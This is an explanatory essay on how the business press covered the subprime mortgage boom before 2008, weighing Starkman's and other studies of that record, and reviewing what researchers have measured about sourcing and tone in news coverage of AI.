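# Why financial journalism missed the 2008 crisis and what AI reporting could learn

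## The mortgage machine and the reporters who covered it

The financial crisis of 2008 began in the American housing market. In the early 2000s lenders made many home loans to people who would struggle to keep up the payments, and investment banks turned those loans into securities and sold them around the world. When house prices stopped rising, the loans failed, and then the securities did. Home prices fell by over a fifth on average between early 2007 and mid-2011, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate, reported in its *Conclusions* that about four million families had by then lost their homes to foreclosure.

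Business journalists covered housing, lenders and Wall Street throughout the boom. They often wrote about rising prices and risky loans but seldom investigated the firms behind them. *Ten years after the financial crisis, business journalism awaits its reckoning* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2018), by Howard Gold, the founding editor of Barrons.com, describes how many were still defending that record a decade later. Reporting on artificial intelligence now raises a similar question about whether journalists can investigate a few powerful companies while learning much of what they know from them.

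### From the broker to the investor

A subprime mortgage is a home loan made at a higher interest rate to a borrower whom lenders judge more likely to default. In *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008) followed a batch of 3,949 of these loans. The loans were worth $881 million and came from New Century Financial, then the country's second-largest subprime lender.

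The average loan in the batch was about $223,000, and more than half of the loans refinanced an existing mortgage. Nearly nine-tenths of the money went into loans with a low "teaser" rate for the first two or three years and a floating rate after that. On a plain two-year version for $225,000, the first payments would be about $1,750 a month. Even if market interest rates never moved, the payment would rise 14% in month 25 and a further 12% in month 31, to roughly $2,240. A borrower who started out spending 40% of income on the mortgage would then be spending just over 50%. According to Ashcraft and Schuermann, lenders probably made such loans because they expected the borrower to refinance before the payment jumped, which is a reasonable plan only while house prices keep rising.

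That borrower would most likely have dealt with a broker. Independent brokers originated about 65% of subprime mortgages in 2005, according to Berndt, Hollifield and Sandas. The broker charged the borrower a fee, collected a second payment from the lender, and had no further stake in whether the borrower kept paying. The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer research group, suggested in *Steered Wrong* that brokers used the complexity of subprime loans to earn more on each one, because borrowers found the costs hard to compare.

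New Century funded its loans mostly with money borrowed from banks for a few weeks at a time, then sold them. Such a lender earned closing fees from the borrower and a profit on the sale. It might sell $100 million of loans for $102 million because the buyer would also receive the future interest. In testimony that appears in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Machine*, Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at New Century, said this had changed the meaning of a good loan from "one that pays" to "one that could be sold". At one point, she said, the company had sold its loans three months ahead, before it had made them.

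The lender did keep some of the risk. New Century gave 26 guarantees about the batch, including one that no borrower was already behind on payments, and a lender that broke such a guarantee generally had to buy the bad loans back. The guarantee protected buyers only if the lender had enough capital to do that. In March 2007 New Century could not meet its banks' demand for more collateral, and a month later it filed for bankruptcy.

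A subsidiary of Goldman Sachs had bought the batch and sold it to a trust, a legal shell set up to own the loans and issue securities. Pooling loans and selling investors claims on the repayments is called securitisation. The bank earned fees, plus whatever investors paid above face value, and the sale to the trust protected both the bank and New Century from losses on the loans as long as the guarantees were true. Another company, Ocwen, earned about $4.4 million a year for collecting the monthly payments. Banks issued subprime securities worth 46% of the year's subprime lending in 2001 and 75% in 2006.

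The trust cut the pool into tranches, slices that take losses in a set order, and different investors bought different slices. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission traced the buyers of a second pool of New Century loans, which Citigroup securitised in 2006. Slices rated triple-A, the top grade, made up 78% of the deal and would lose money last. Their buyers included Fannie Mae, one of two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, and funds and banks in China, Germany, Italy and France. Riskier middle slices made up 21%. The remaining 1% would absorb the first losses, and Citigroup kept part of it.

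Many of these buyers had neither the data nor the skill to examine the loans, so they relied on rating agencies, firms such as Moody's that grade how likely a security is to pay investors back. The sellers paid the agencies' fees, and such deals brought Moody's 44% of its revenue in a single year. Ashcraft and Schuermann saw the conflict of interest but doubted that agencies would deliberately inflate grades, since their business depended on their reputation. They thought bad models, which lenders learned to exploit, were a more important cause of the wrong grades. In one week of July 2007, the agencies downgraded securities from almost half of the previous year's deals of this type.

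The middle slices were the hardest to sell, so Wall Street turned to the collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, a security that a bank makes by pooling debts, often the middle slices of mortgage securities, and slicing the pool again. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* quotes a Credit Suisse banker who told an industry conference that buyers for those slices had been scarce, "so we created the investor." Rating agencies gave most of each CDO a triple-A grade, arguing that if one mortgage security went bad, the others probably would not. Managers, underwriters, agencies and insurers all earned fees on the dollar volume of the deals. One CDO, Kleros Real Estate Funding III, bought a piece of the Citigroup deal, and at least half of its own lower slices went into other CDOs.

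Bitner (2010), a former subprime lender, told the commission that the division of labour gave each player "plausible deniability": the broker said quality was the lender's concern, and the lender said it had followed the investment firm's guidelines. Yet the banks had not really got rid of the risk. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of the supposedly safest CDO slices, and the insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on others. Trouble among homeowners in California and Florida therefore spread to the largest financial firms in the world, which made the link between lenders and Wall Street the story most worth reporting.

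In *Power Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2009), former *Wall Street Journal* reporter Dean Starkman wrote that subprime lending grew from $200 billion in 2002, or 6.9% of all mortgages, to $600 billion in 2006, or 20%. Ashcraft and Schuermann put the 2002 figure at $231 billion and give the same figure for 2006. They found the biggest yearly jump in 2004, from $335 billion to $540 billion. Starkman also wrote that CDO production rose from next to nothing in 2000 to half a trillion dollars in 2006.

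### From the price peak to Lehman Brothers

The collapse took about two and a half years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Financial Crisis* and The Christian Science Monitor's *Timeline on the Great Recession* list its main dates. House prices peaked in early 2006 or a year later, depending on the index.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2006 | US house prices peak | Columbia Journalism Review |
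| February and March 2007 | More than 25 subprime lenders declare bankruptcy | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 2 April 2007 | New Century files for bankruptcy | Ashcraft and Schuermann |
| July 2007 | The investment bank Bear Stearns announces that two of its hedge funds have lost almost all their investors' capital | Council on Foreign Relations |
| August 2007 | Money-market investors grow wary of anything exposed to subprime loans | Federal Reserve History |
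| 9 October 2007 | The Dow Jones share index reaches a record 14,164 | The Christian Science Monitor |
| December 2007 | The recession begins | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 16 March 2008 | Bear Stearns collapses and JPMorgan Chase buys it | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 7 September 2008 | The government takes over Fannie Mae and its sister company Freddie Mac | The Christian Science Monitor |
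| 15 September 2008 | Lehman Brothers files the largest bankruptcy in US history | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 16 September 2008 | The Federal Reserve rescues AIG | The Christian Science Monitor |

Share prices hit a record six months after New Century went bankrupt, so a reader who followed only the stock market had little reason to worry in the autumn of 2007. By then a warning was of little use. Judging the press fairly means looking at what journalists published before the crisis became a major news story. Starkman chose the end of June 2007 as the cutoff, when the trouble at the Bear Stearns funds was already public.

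### Who covered Wall Street, and for whom

The financial press had plenty of reporters. Starkman's study in the Columbia Journalism Review covered the nine outlets that he and his colleagues considered the most influential: the magazines *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Week*; the news agency Bloomberg; and the newspapers the *Financial Times*, *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. In 2009 Bloomberg employed 2,300 business journalists, the *Journal* more than 700 and *The New York Times* about 110. The *Journal* alone published about 220,000 stories between the start of 2000 and the middle of 2007.

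Much of that work served investors. Starkman separates the investor's point of view from the citizen's, and thinks the business press was better at the first. For example, New Century's lending grew by 59% a year between 2000 and 2004. An investor would want to know whether that growth would last, while a citizen might ask who was borrowing, on what terms, and what the salespeople had told them. Newspapers did warn home buyers about particular kinds of mortgage, but usually in the consumer pages and without investigating the companies that sold them.

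Starkman argues more broadly that accountability reporting uncovered a story that access reporting missed. Access reporting relies on information from powerful people and institutions, and produces scoops, exclusives and profiles. Accountability reporting gathers information about those institutions, usually from documents, former employees and the people they have harmed. Starkman makes this argument in *The great story* (2014), an extract in Columbia Journalism Review from his book *The Watchdog That Didn't Bark*.

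In October 2006 the *Journal* took readers inside the contest to become a partner at Goldman Sachs, a subject that depends on insiders who are willing to talk. Mike Hudson and Scott Reckard of the *Los Angeles Times* did not need Ameriquest's goodwill for their February 2005 investigation of the company, a leading subprime lender. "Workers Say Lender Ran 'Boiler Rooms'" drew on court documents and interviews with customers and former employees, who described relentless telephone selling.

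Newspapers and reporters don't fit neatly into the two camps. Hudson later moved to the *Journal*, where in June 2007 he published an account of Lehman's subprime business that drew on 25 former employees. Access reporting isn't necessarily soft, either. Starkman told the Columbia Journalism Review in 2018 that nobody doubted business reporters were diligent and, in their way, adversarial. He complained that the way they defined their job led them to the wrong questions.

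### The AI beat in late 2026

AI reporting centres on fewer companies. The strongest models come from a handful of frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. More than a billion people use AI, so the subject reaches well beyond the technology pages. A reporter can try a released model, which nobody could do with a slice of a CDO. But some of the companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and reporters have to learn about those from people who have access to them.

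Much of the detailed public information about these models comes from the companies that make them. When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, the tests its staff ran and the risks they found. Outside evaluators also test models or review company claims, but they need the company's permission to examine a model before its release.

The mortgage trade had rough equivalents of AI system cards and evaluators' reports. The trust that bought New Century's loans filed a public prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, and Ashcraft and Schuermann took most of their details of the deal from it. Rating agencies supplied the second opinion by selling grades. But securities law governs a prospectus, while an AI company has far more say over what goes into a system card. Investors relied on the agencies'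 grades to decide what to buy, whereas evaluators' reports have no such fixed role in chatbot sales. AI also has nothing like the chain of sales that passed mortgage risk from one firm to the next.

Financial reporters before 2008 and AI reporters now may share a working situation, in which they cover rich, technically difficult companies that control much of the information about themselves. The usual explanations for the press's record before 2008 all concern that situation: reporters needed access, came to see the industry as their sources saw it, could not follow the products, or worked for newsrooms that could no longer pay for long investigations. Each of these would leave traces in the work, such as whom reporters quote, which documents they read, and which stories their editors fund. Researchers can look for those traces in AI coverage now and check how well the evidence from 2008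 supports each explanation. Because this tests claims about how reporting works, it does not depend on AI ending in a crash.

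## How much warning the press gave before 2008

Journalists warned about house prices and risky mortgages before 2008, but the big national outlets rarely investigated the firms behind them in the years of fastest growth. Hardly anyone, in journalism or outside it, predicted how losses would spread from one firm to the next. Journalists and their critics have argued about the press's record since 2008, often without addressing the same claims. Two groups of researchers have measured parts of that record, but weaknesses in their work limit what it can prove.

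### Starkman's list of 730 stories

In late 2008, senior editors were saying that they had warned the public and been ignored. Dean Starkman set out to test that claim. In *The Backstory*, an interview about the project, he told Vora that this was a factual question, because the stories either existed or did not. He and two colleagues, Elinore Longobardi and Megan McGinley, read at least 2,000 stories over three months.

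*The List* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2009) describes how the team searched Starkman's nine outlets for coverage from 1 January 2000 to 30 June 2007. Using Factiva, a database of news articles, they paired the names of six Wall Street firms and eight lenders with terms such as "predatory lending", "securitization" and "collateralized debt obligations". They then asked the outlets to send in their best work, and all but *The Washington Post* did. As a last check, they searched for the names of reporters they knew had done good work on the subject.

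The list had about 730 stories when "Power Problem" came out, and only some were warnings. The team sorted them into seven colour-coded categories, with red for strong warnings and green for milder ones. They also included flattering profiles and routine news to show readers what ordinary coverage looked like. Starkman compared the total with the 220,000 stories in *The Wall Street Journal* alone, but most of those had nothing to do with mortgages. The monthly rate is more useful. Over 90 months, the nine outlets together averaged about eight listed stories a month, or less than one each, even counting the flattering ones.

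The toughest stories came early. In March 2000 *The New York Times*, working with ABC News, linked the lender First Alliance to Lehman Brothers and other Wall Street firms. The reporters quoted a 27-page sales manual that taught loan officers to find common ground with customers and make them laugh. A month later *Business Week* ranked the firms that turned subprime loans into securities and put Lehman first. In December 2001 the *Journal* described how large lenders persuaded poor homeowners to replace interest-free loans from the charity Habitat for Humanity with loans whose rates could climb to the mid-teens or higher. It also found that the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks, often sided with banks against consumers.

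From 2004 the same outlets wrote mainly for home buyers and investors. In September 2004, *Fortune* ran more than 4,500 words on whether the housing boom was over. The *Journal* explained the traps in particular mortgages, such as penalties for early repayment. Starkman called these real warnings, and he found talk of a housing bubble as early as autumn 2001. But he found no independent investigation of Countrywide, New Century, Bear Stearns, Lehman or Merrill Lynch published from 2004 to 2006. The *Los Angeles Times* reports on Ameriquest were the major exception. The press rushed to catch up in late 2006 and early 2007, as lenders began to fail.

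Longobardi later measured the same dip with a method that relied less on the team's judgement. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *How 'Subprime' Crushed 'Predatory'* (2009), she counted how often major news and business publications used the phrase "predatory lending". They used it about 700 times a year in 2002 and 2003, fewer than 500 times a year from 2004 to 2006, and more than 1,000 times in 2007. The dip began just as subprime lending jumped by more than half in one year. The count is an imperfect measure of coverage, because it partly reflects state attorneys general's heavy use of the phrase in their campaign against bad lenders, and because a reporter could describe the practice without it.

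Starkman's list has obvious flaws. His team decided what counted as a warning, with no outside check, and started from a hunch that the press had failed. Factiva held little from the *Los Angeles Times*, Bloomberg or the *Financial Times*, and outlets that sent in more stories may look better than they should. These flaws do little damage to his main finding, that strong investigations of Wall Street's subprime business were missing from 2004 to 2006. He published the whole list and asked readers to send in anything he had overlooked, and a few such investigations would have been enough to refute the finding.

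A more serious problem is that Starkman didn't count how often the same nine outlets investigated powerful companies in other industries or in earlier booms. Readers therefore can't tell from his list whether mortgage reporting was unusually timid or typical of business reporting.

His explanation for the drop after 2003 is also weaker than his evidence for the drop itself. He argued that regulators and reporters helped each other early in the decade. More than half the states passed laws against predatory lending between 1999 and 2004, Citigroup signed a $240 million settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, and the lender Household agreed to pay a group of states $484 million. Then federal regulators eased off and fought the states that wanted to go on. He thinks the press eased off in response, though he told Vora that this part was speculative. Martha Hamilton, who edited Wall Street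 coverage at *The Washington Post*, gave a simpler reason in the Columbia Journalism Review's *What We Learned In the Meltdown* (2009). She said financial reporters were busy with the trials and other fallout from earlier accounting scandals such as Enron and WorldCom.

### Three newspapers and three crises

In *Reporting the Global Financial Crisis* (2017), Knowles, Phillips and Lidberg compared coverage of the 2007–2008 crisis with coverage of the early 1990s recession and the 2000 dot-com crash in three general-readership newspapers, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and *The Sydney Morning Herald*. They searched for articles using a set of terms for each crisis and kept the relevant ones by financial, business and economics journalists, 1,207 in all.

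They also set a turning point for each crisis, the date it became a major news story. The searches ran from 24 months before that date to 14 months after it. The share of articles published before the turning point fell from one crisis to the next, from 60% to 20% to 8%, and the researchers concluded that the press was giving the public less and less warning.

| Crisis | Turning point | Articles | Share before | Number before | Number after |
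|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s recession | November 1990 | 384 | 60% | about 230 | about 154 |
| Dot-com crash | March 2000 | 277 | 20% | about 55 | about 222 |
| Global financial crisis | August 2007 | 546 | 8% | about 44 | about 502 |

The number of articles published before the turning point fell from about 230 in the first crisis to 55 in the second and 44 in the third. Between the second and third crises, the number published afterwards more than doubled. If the newspapers had written no more after August 2007 than they did after March 2000, roughly one article in six would have come before the turning point, not one in twelve. So the early share fell from 20% to 8% mostly because there was so much to write about once the banks were in trouble.

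Even the 8% is doubtful. In a note, Knowles and colleagues give shares of 17.2% for *The New York Times*, 13.8% for *The Guardian* and 17.6% for *The Sydney Morning Herald*, which cannot combine to make 8%. If the separate figures are right, the newspapers published between 75 and 96 early articles, more than they published before the dot-com crash. The paper also describes the 48 articles from August 2007 as 22% of the set, but 48 out of 546 is about 9%.

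The first turning point, the month in which all three countries slipped into recession, also has two dates, November 1990 in the main text and November 1988 in a note. The later date is probably right, since a search starting two years before it would begin in November 1988. If the researchers actually divided the articles at the earlier date, the 60% would mean something quite different.

The search terms matter more than these slips. The researchers chose them based on what had caused each crash. The 1990 list included "monetary policy", which newspapers cover all the time, and interest rates turned out to be the biggest topic in that set. The 2008 list included "collateralised debt obligations" and "mortgage-backed securities", which a general newspaper had little reason to mention until they failed. An investigation of a lender's sales methods might contain none of the 2008 terms.

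The search covered 24 months before each turning point and 14 after, so evenly spread coverage would put 63% of the articles before it. The 60% for 1990 is close to that. Newspapers may have given plenty of warning, or they may only write about monetary policy at a steady rate. Starkman used hindsight too, searching for firms that later got into trouble, but that made early warnings easier to find, so their scarcity is more convincing.

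The percentages therefore can't show that warnings declined over three decades. The researchers' reading of the articles is more informative. They found only 15 sceptical articles about the internet boom from before March 2000, more than half of them in the Australian paper and only one in the British paper. They also found few warnings from before August 2007, mostly in articles about jobs and household finances. In one of these, from August 2005, Eduardo Porter of *The New York Times* described an appraiser's apprentice who had borrowed too much to keep up with the market. In a summary for The Conversation, the researchers added that economics journalists gave more warnings than financial journalists.

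One of the three authors coded all the articles, supervised by the other two. No one else coded them independently, so it is unknown how much another reader would have agreed about which ones were sceptical.

The same person recorded the first two sources quoted in each article, on the theory that the people quoted first usually set its direction. In all three crises the newspapers quoted business people, analysts and public relations staff most, and members of the public, academics and non-governmental organisations least. The range of sources was wider in 1990 than in either later crisis. Public relations staff became more prominent in the six months after each turning point. The method probably undercounts ordinary people because, as the researchers point out, they tend to appear lower down in a story.

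This fits the complaint that reporters saw finance through the industry's eyes, but it can't be the whole explanation. Business sources were already among the most quoted in the 1990 articles, yet the researchers report that those articles discussed a possible recession for two full years before it came.

### The journalists' defence

Chris Roush, a professor of business journalism at the University of North Carolina, made the fullest case for the press in *Unheeded Warnings* (2009). He went through the main outlets and found warnings in all of them. Shawn Tully of *Fortune* questioned house prices in October 2002. The *Journal* ran front-page stories in May 2005 on homeowners with too much debt and in March 2006 on the dangers of adjustable-rate mortgages. Allan Sloan, a *Fortune* columnist, told Roush, "This is one time that we did what we were supposed to do."

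Roush is right that journalists warned people, and Starkman never denied it. Starkman wrote that the mortgage stories usually ran inside the paper, which made them look unimportant, but Roush's examples show that some ran on the front page.

Starkman's better objection was to the dates of Roush's evidence. Roush said that the main outlets had covered the dangers amply before spring 2007, when the first signs of trouble appeared. Yet some of his evidence came from 2007, when lenders were already going bankrupt: a March series in the *Charlotte Observer* about a homebuilder, an August column in the *Washington Post*, and 11 prize-winning entries.

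"We called it right and we called it early," Diana Henriques of *The New York Times* told an audience at Southern Methodist University, according to its student newspaper, *The Daily Campus*. Her main example was also from 2007, when her paper published warnings steadily throughout the year. These warnings came before Lehman fell, but too late for anyone who had taken out a bad mortgage in 2005.

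Henriques thought the audience bore much of the responsibility. In a talk covered by the GW Hatchet (*Economics reporter critiques media, public over crisis*, 2008), she said the public had failed to respond to repeated warnings. She blamed rolling news channels that spent less and less time on each issue, executives who couldn't explain their business, and politicians who taught people to distrust the press. Starkman replied that this sounded like a lender telling customers they should have read the documents.

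He also pointed out that readers who did pay attention were getting the opposite message. In December 2004 the *Journal* ran a feature on how Countrywide wrote "mortgages for the masses", and in January 2007 *Forbes* published an admiring piece on Goldman Sachs. In a television debate reported by the Columbia Journalism Review, Kathy Kristof of the *Los Angeles Times* admitted that journalists had been early but after a while asked themselves "how many times can I do that story?" and stopped.

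People who relied on general news heard even less. They could follow it closely and still miss what the business pages were printing. *Three Years, Three Stories*, the Benton Institute's summary of the Pew Research Center's index of mainstream coverage, reports that the economy got minimal attention in 2007, then took up about a fifth of the news space studied in 2009.

Henriques's work gives good reason to doubt that nobody was listening. She wrote a series on lenders who sold high-cost loans to military families, and Congress held hearings and banned the practice. She also helped report the First Alliance story of March 2000, which Starkman thought came close to the ideal. One series proves little, and soldiers are sympathetic victims, but her stories about what particular lenders did to particular people got a response that years of stories about a housing bubble did not.

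#### Did anyone investigate the firms?

The *Journal* began questioning the giant mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on its front page in July 2000, while they were still powerful. Its national editor, Marcus Brauchli, told Roush that Fannie Mae's chief executive summoned him in 2001 to complain about the tone. In August 2002 the paper reported concern that the failure of either company could endanger the whole economy. Starkman gave little weight to this coverage because Fannie and Freddie had followed private firms into subprime lending. That is a fair point about who started it, but the *Journal*'s warning was a good one, because the government had to take over both companies in September 2008.

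Roush also cited research by Greg Miller, then at Harvard Business School, on more than 260 cases of accounting fraud. Business journalists had identified nearly a third of them before the regulator or the company announced an investigation. These cases aren't evidence that reporters investigated mortgages. They do suggest that the business press knew how to expose a company without waiting for a regulator, which if anything makes the gap in mortgage coverage harder to excuse.

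Heidi Moore, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, attacked Starkman's work on Twitter as "obviously fake 'research'" because he had listed 737 articles out of hundreds of thousands. Starkman replied in the *Columbia Journalism Review* that his team had screened many thousands of articles to find the 737. He also went through the examples she had sent. Several came from regional papers such as *The Boston Globe* and *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, and others appeared after June 2007 or in publications he hadn't studied.

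This answered Moore only for Starkman's nine national outlets. People in Atlanta had a good local series. Starkman took the regional work as proof that a determined reporter could get the story, and he was right, but it also means that the claim that "the press" failed to investigate holds only for the big national business outlets.

The remaining disagreement is small, as responses to one article show. In September 2006 *Business Week* ran a cover story by Mara Der Hovanesian called "Nightmare Mortgages". Roush wrote that it covered everything from deceptive loan practices to the investors who bought risky loans. Moore thought it was the kind of story about Wall Street and subprime that Starkman said nobody had written. Starkman called it excellent, but said it was really about the mortgages. All three praised the article but disagreed about whether mentioning the buyers of the loans counted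 as investigating them, which it does not.

Katie Benner of *Fortune* explained why stories alleging fraud are rarer than stories about bubbles. In an extract published in Talking Biz News' *How business journalists missed the biggest story on their beat* (2008), she said it was much easier to call something a bubble than a fraud. A reporter can support a bubble story with price charts and quotes from a worried economist, but an accusation of fraud requires documents or witnesses, and the company will fight it.

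Some journalists who came close to the story later described how they missed it. In June 2005, Hamilton and a colleague went to the Bond Market Association, a trade group, for an afternoon briefing on CDOs. They learned more about how the products worked and heard many assurances that the people trading them were watching the risks, but they left without a story. The reporters covering subprime loans sat downstairs, in the separate Real Estate section. Hamilton wrote in 2009 that she wished she had walked down and asked them about the connection between the loans and CDOs.

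Jane Bryant Quinn, a personal finance columnist, had a similar regret. PBS NewsHour's *Business Media Ask Themselves* (2009) covered a panel that business editors held in April 2009 on whether 9,000 journalists had missed the story. Quinn told the panel that she had written good pieces on risky mortgages but hadn't thought about "following the daisy chain back". She and Hamilton had each seen one end of the business that linked home loans to Wall Street.

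#### Did anyone predict the collapse?

Robert Teitelman, editor of the financial magazine *The Deal*, asked why anyone expected financial reporters to predict the future. In an article quoted in Talking Biz News' *Financial journalism and its critics* (2009), he argued that investigative reporters describe things that have already happened. Many reporters sensed a bubble, he said, but nobody correctly predicted the timing or the complicated chain of events that followed when subprime loans went bad. He argued that if someone had laid it all out in advance, it would have been luck, and nobody would have acted on it.

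Bethany McLean, who helped expose Enron, wrote a book about the crisis with Joe Nocera. She told the Columbia Journalism Review in 2018 that they had found people who saw parts of the problem, but nobody who had described how it would bring down every firm on Wall Street. Hamilton similarly thought it would have taken a miracle for business journalists to foresee the scale of the crisis.

Reporters probably could not have been expected to judge the danger better than the experts did. In May 2007 the chairman of the Federal Reserve was still saying that the trouble in subprime loans would be contained. AIG, whose business was pricing risk, misjudged the risks it was insuring.

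But Starkman wanted reporters to describe what lenders and banks were doing at the time, so the defence that nobody could have predicted the collapse doesn't answer his criticism. A reporter can find out that a loan officer is forging signatures without predicting a crash. Mike Hudson's *Journal* investigation of Lehman's subprime business, published in June 2007, used lawsuits that, Starkman noted, had been open to reporters for years.

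McLean also argued that journalists are only as good as their sources, and that there was no sceptical source whom reporters could have called but didn't. Her argument holds for the collapse of the banking system but not for the lending itself, because state officials were warning about bad loans and borrowers were suing over them.

Teitelman also objected to Starkman's distinction between writing for investors and writing for citizens. Roush (2012), in *Why the decline of business journalism isn't accurate*, quoted him saying that changes in retirement plans had pushed millions of Americans into the stock market in the 1980s and 1990s. A paper that wrote for investors was therefore writing for a large part of the public. That explains why editors ordered so many stories about which shares to buy, but it doesn't explain as well why they didn't order others, because those same savers would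 have wanted to know if the bank whose shares they owned was buying fraudulent loans.

### What changed afterwards

Business journalists were more critical of their work when their names were withheld. In January 2009 the firm Abrams Research ran a confidential survey of reporters, many at outlets such as CNBC, the *Journal* and *The New York Times*. Nearly two-thirds said that coverage before the crisis could have been better, according to an Associated Press report that Talking Biz News quoted. But when asked who deserved the most blame, 45 chose banks, 44 regulators, nine consumers and only two the media.

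At the time, Hamilton suggested that property reporters and markets reporters have lunch together and compare notes. Hamilton also advised reporters to follow the debt markets as closely as the stock market and to stop relying on experts who earned their living from the products they were explaining. Greg Ip, then at *The Economist*, wanted a prize for prescience that would reward work from several years earlier, because the Pulitzer Prizes only consider the previous year's.

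Howard Gold interviewed leading business journalists for the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 2018 and found little sign that the profession had reckoned with its failure. Paul Steiger, who ran the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom from 1991 to 2007, said nobody had admitted that they had got it wrong and needed new people. Gillian Tett of the *Financial Times*, one of the few reporters who had questioned the credit markets before the crisis, thought journalists had started looking beneath the surface a bit more, but not nearly enough. Gold contrasted business journalists with political reporters, who pledged after the 2016 election to spend more on covering the people and places they had overlooked.

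Some of his interviewees had since become more critical. In 2008 Sloan had said that the press did its job. Ten years later he called the crisis "a failure of everything" but still objected to singling out journalism. Jesse Eisinger, whose *Journal* columns on derivatives Roush had held up as an example of good warning, was much harsher, describing a "colossal failure" to understand mortgage securities and to raise nearly enough alarm. Floyd Norris of *The New York Times*, another of Roush's examples, had already told Hamilton in 2009 that he wished he had taken the time to understand CDOs. It is hard to argue that the press did all it could when some of the best journalists on the beat thought they had fallen short.

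Several journalists thought the work had improved. Eisinger said coverage of Wall Street had become more sophisticated and journalists warier of big banks and complicated products. Larry Ingrassia, the business editor of *The New York Times* during the crisis, said reporters increasingly felt they had to ask tougher questions, after what he called a failure to imagine the worst. But McLean said cuts had "hollowed out" magazines like *Fortune* and *Forbes*, and Starkman believed that reporting built on access to executives had become even more dominant.

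All of this is opinion from people with reputations at stake, and Starkman's list can't settle who is right because it stops in 2007. In 2018, Gold skimmed a couple of months of financial news to see which possible causes of the next crisis worried journalists, so he had no reason to count investigations. He found plenty of stories about overpriced shares, student debt, subprime car loans and underfunded pensions. But the press was also good at stories like these in 2005, when it was warning about house prices.

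## What studies of AI coverage have measured

Researchers have studied AI news more systematically than anyone studied mortgage news before 2008. They have counted the people reporters quote, judged how worried the articles sound and sorted the dangers they mention. Starkman looked for stories about the conduct of particular Wall Street firms, but none of these researchers set out to do the same for AI companies. So critics of AI reporting can cite good figures on how much of the news starts with a company announcement, while defenders can cite equally good ones on how much of it is already negative.

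### Who speaks, and what starts a story

Critics' best-known figure on AI coverage is eight years old and comes from *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), which examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned companies' products, announcements or initiatives. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release on the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Twelve percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. The researchers thought reporters often repeated companies' claims about AI and rarely asked whether it was the best answer to problems such as cancer or coffee delivery.

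The study's other well-known figure, on industry sources, has been reported in two ways. According to the press release, a third of the articles relied on industry sources. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a later commentary from the Reuters Institute, which produced the study, says that a third of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia. The second version fits the study's own summary, which describes industry as the largest group of sources but not the majority. The commentary adds that a Canadian team found much the same and concluded that technology news in Canada "tends to be techno-optimistic".

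All the British articles appeared at least four years before ChatGPT. More recent counts of who gets quoted disagree. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, sampled *New York Times* articles from the first three months of 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Of everyone mentioned in the articles, quoted or not, 3.5% came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that reporters called company staff "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". This is the most lopsided result in the recent research, but its evidence is among the thinnest, since it covers one newspaper over three months and Barakat doesn't give the number of articles.

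A larger German study found a more even split between company representatives and scientists. Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026), in *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, collected 905 articles about ChatGPT and similar tools, published in ten newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. Software picked out people's names, and a coder then classified the speakers, who made 1,247 appearances. Company representatives accounted for 30.1% of these, scientists for 29.8% and politicians for 12%. But some of the scientists worked in company laboratories such as Google DeepMind. When the researchers counted every scientist with ties of this kind as a company voice, the company share rose to 34.4% and the scientists' share fell to 25.5%. They warn that this may overcount company voices, because some of those scientists may not have worked for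 businesses.

Lüders and colleagues also asked what kind of knowledge each speaker had. Of the speakers who qualified as experts, 41% knew how to build AI tools, and most of these worked for AI or software companies. A quarter could assess AI's social or ethical effects. Only a fifth studied how the technology works, and nearly all of those were scientists. Such experts matter most to a reporter checking a company's claim about its model. The sample leaves out two of Germany's leading papers, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, which might have quoted more of these experts.

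The newer studies offer much less evidence on what prompts a story. The best clue is the German timeline, in which coverage peaked in the spring of 2023, around the time of an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In April, people who build or evaluate AI overtook ordinary users as the most quoted speakers. Lüders and colleagues suggest that the letter may have caused this change. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as the letter, and that launch could explain the peak in coverage equally well. Nobody can say whether 60% is still about right until someone repeats the 2018 count on recent articles.

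### How negative the coverage is

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) provides the best evidence for the other side. Piper and Pearman used Factiva, the database Starkman's team had used, to search twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. They kept 8,924 articles about AI and, for comparison, drew another 4,000 from the articles they rejected, which included some about Air India.

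Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then each wrote the moral of every article in one sentence, reduced it to a few keywords, named the industries involved and labelled the article positive, negative or neutral. Human readers checked the keywords for 100 articles and found 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. But the two models' lists of the most common keywords overlapped only loosely, so the broad pattern is more reliable than individual keywords.

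About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. The morals of North American articles stood out for words such as "skepticism", "exploitation" and "greed", while "prosperity" and "cooperation" were more common elsewhere. Morals that urged caution were 15.1 percentage points more frequent in North America.

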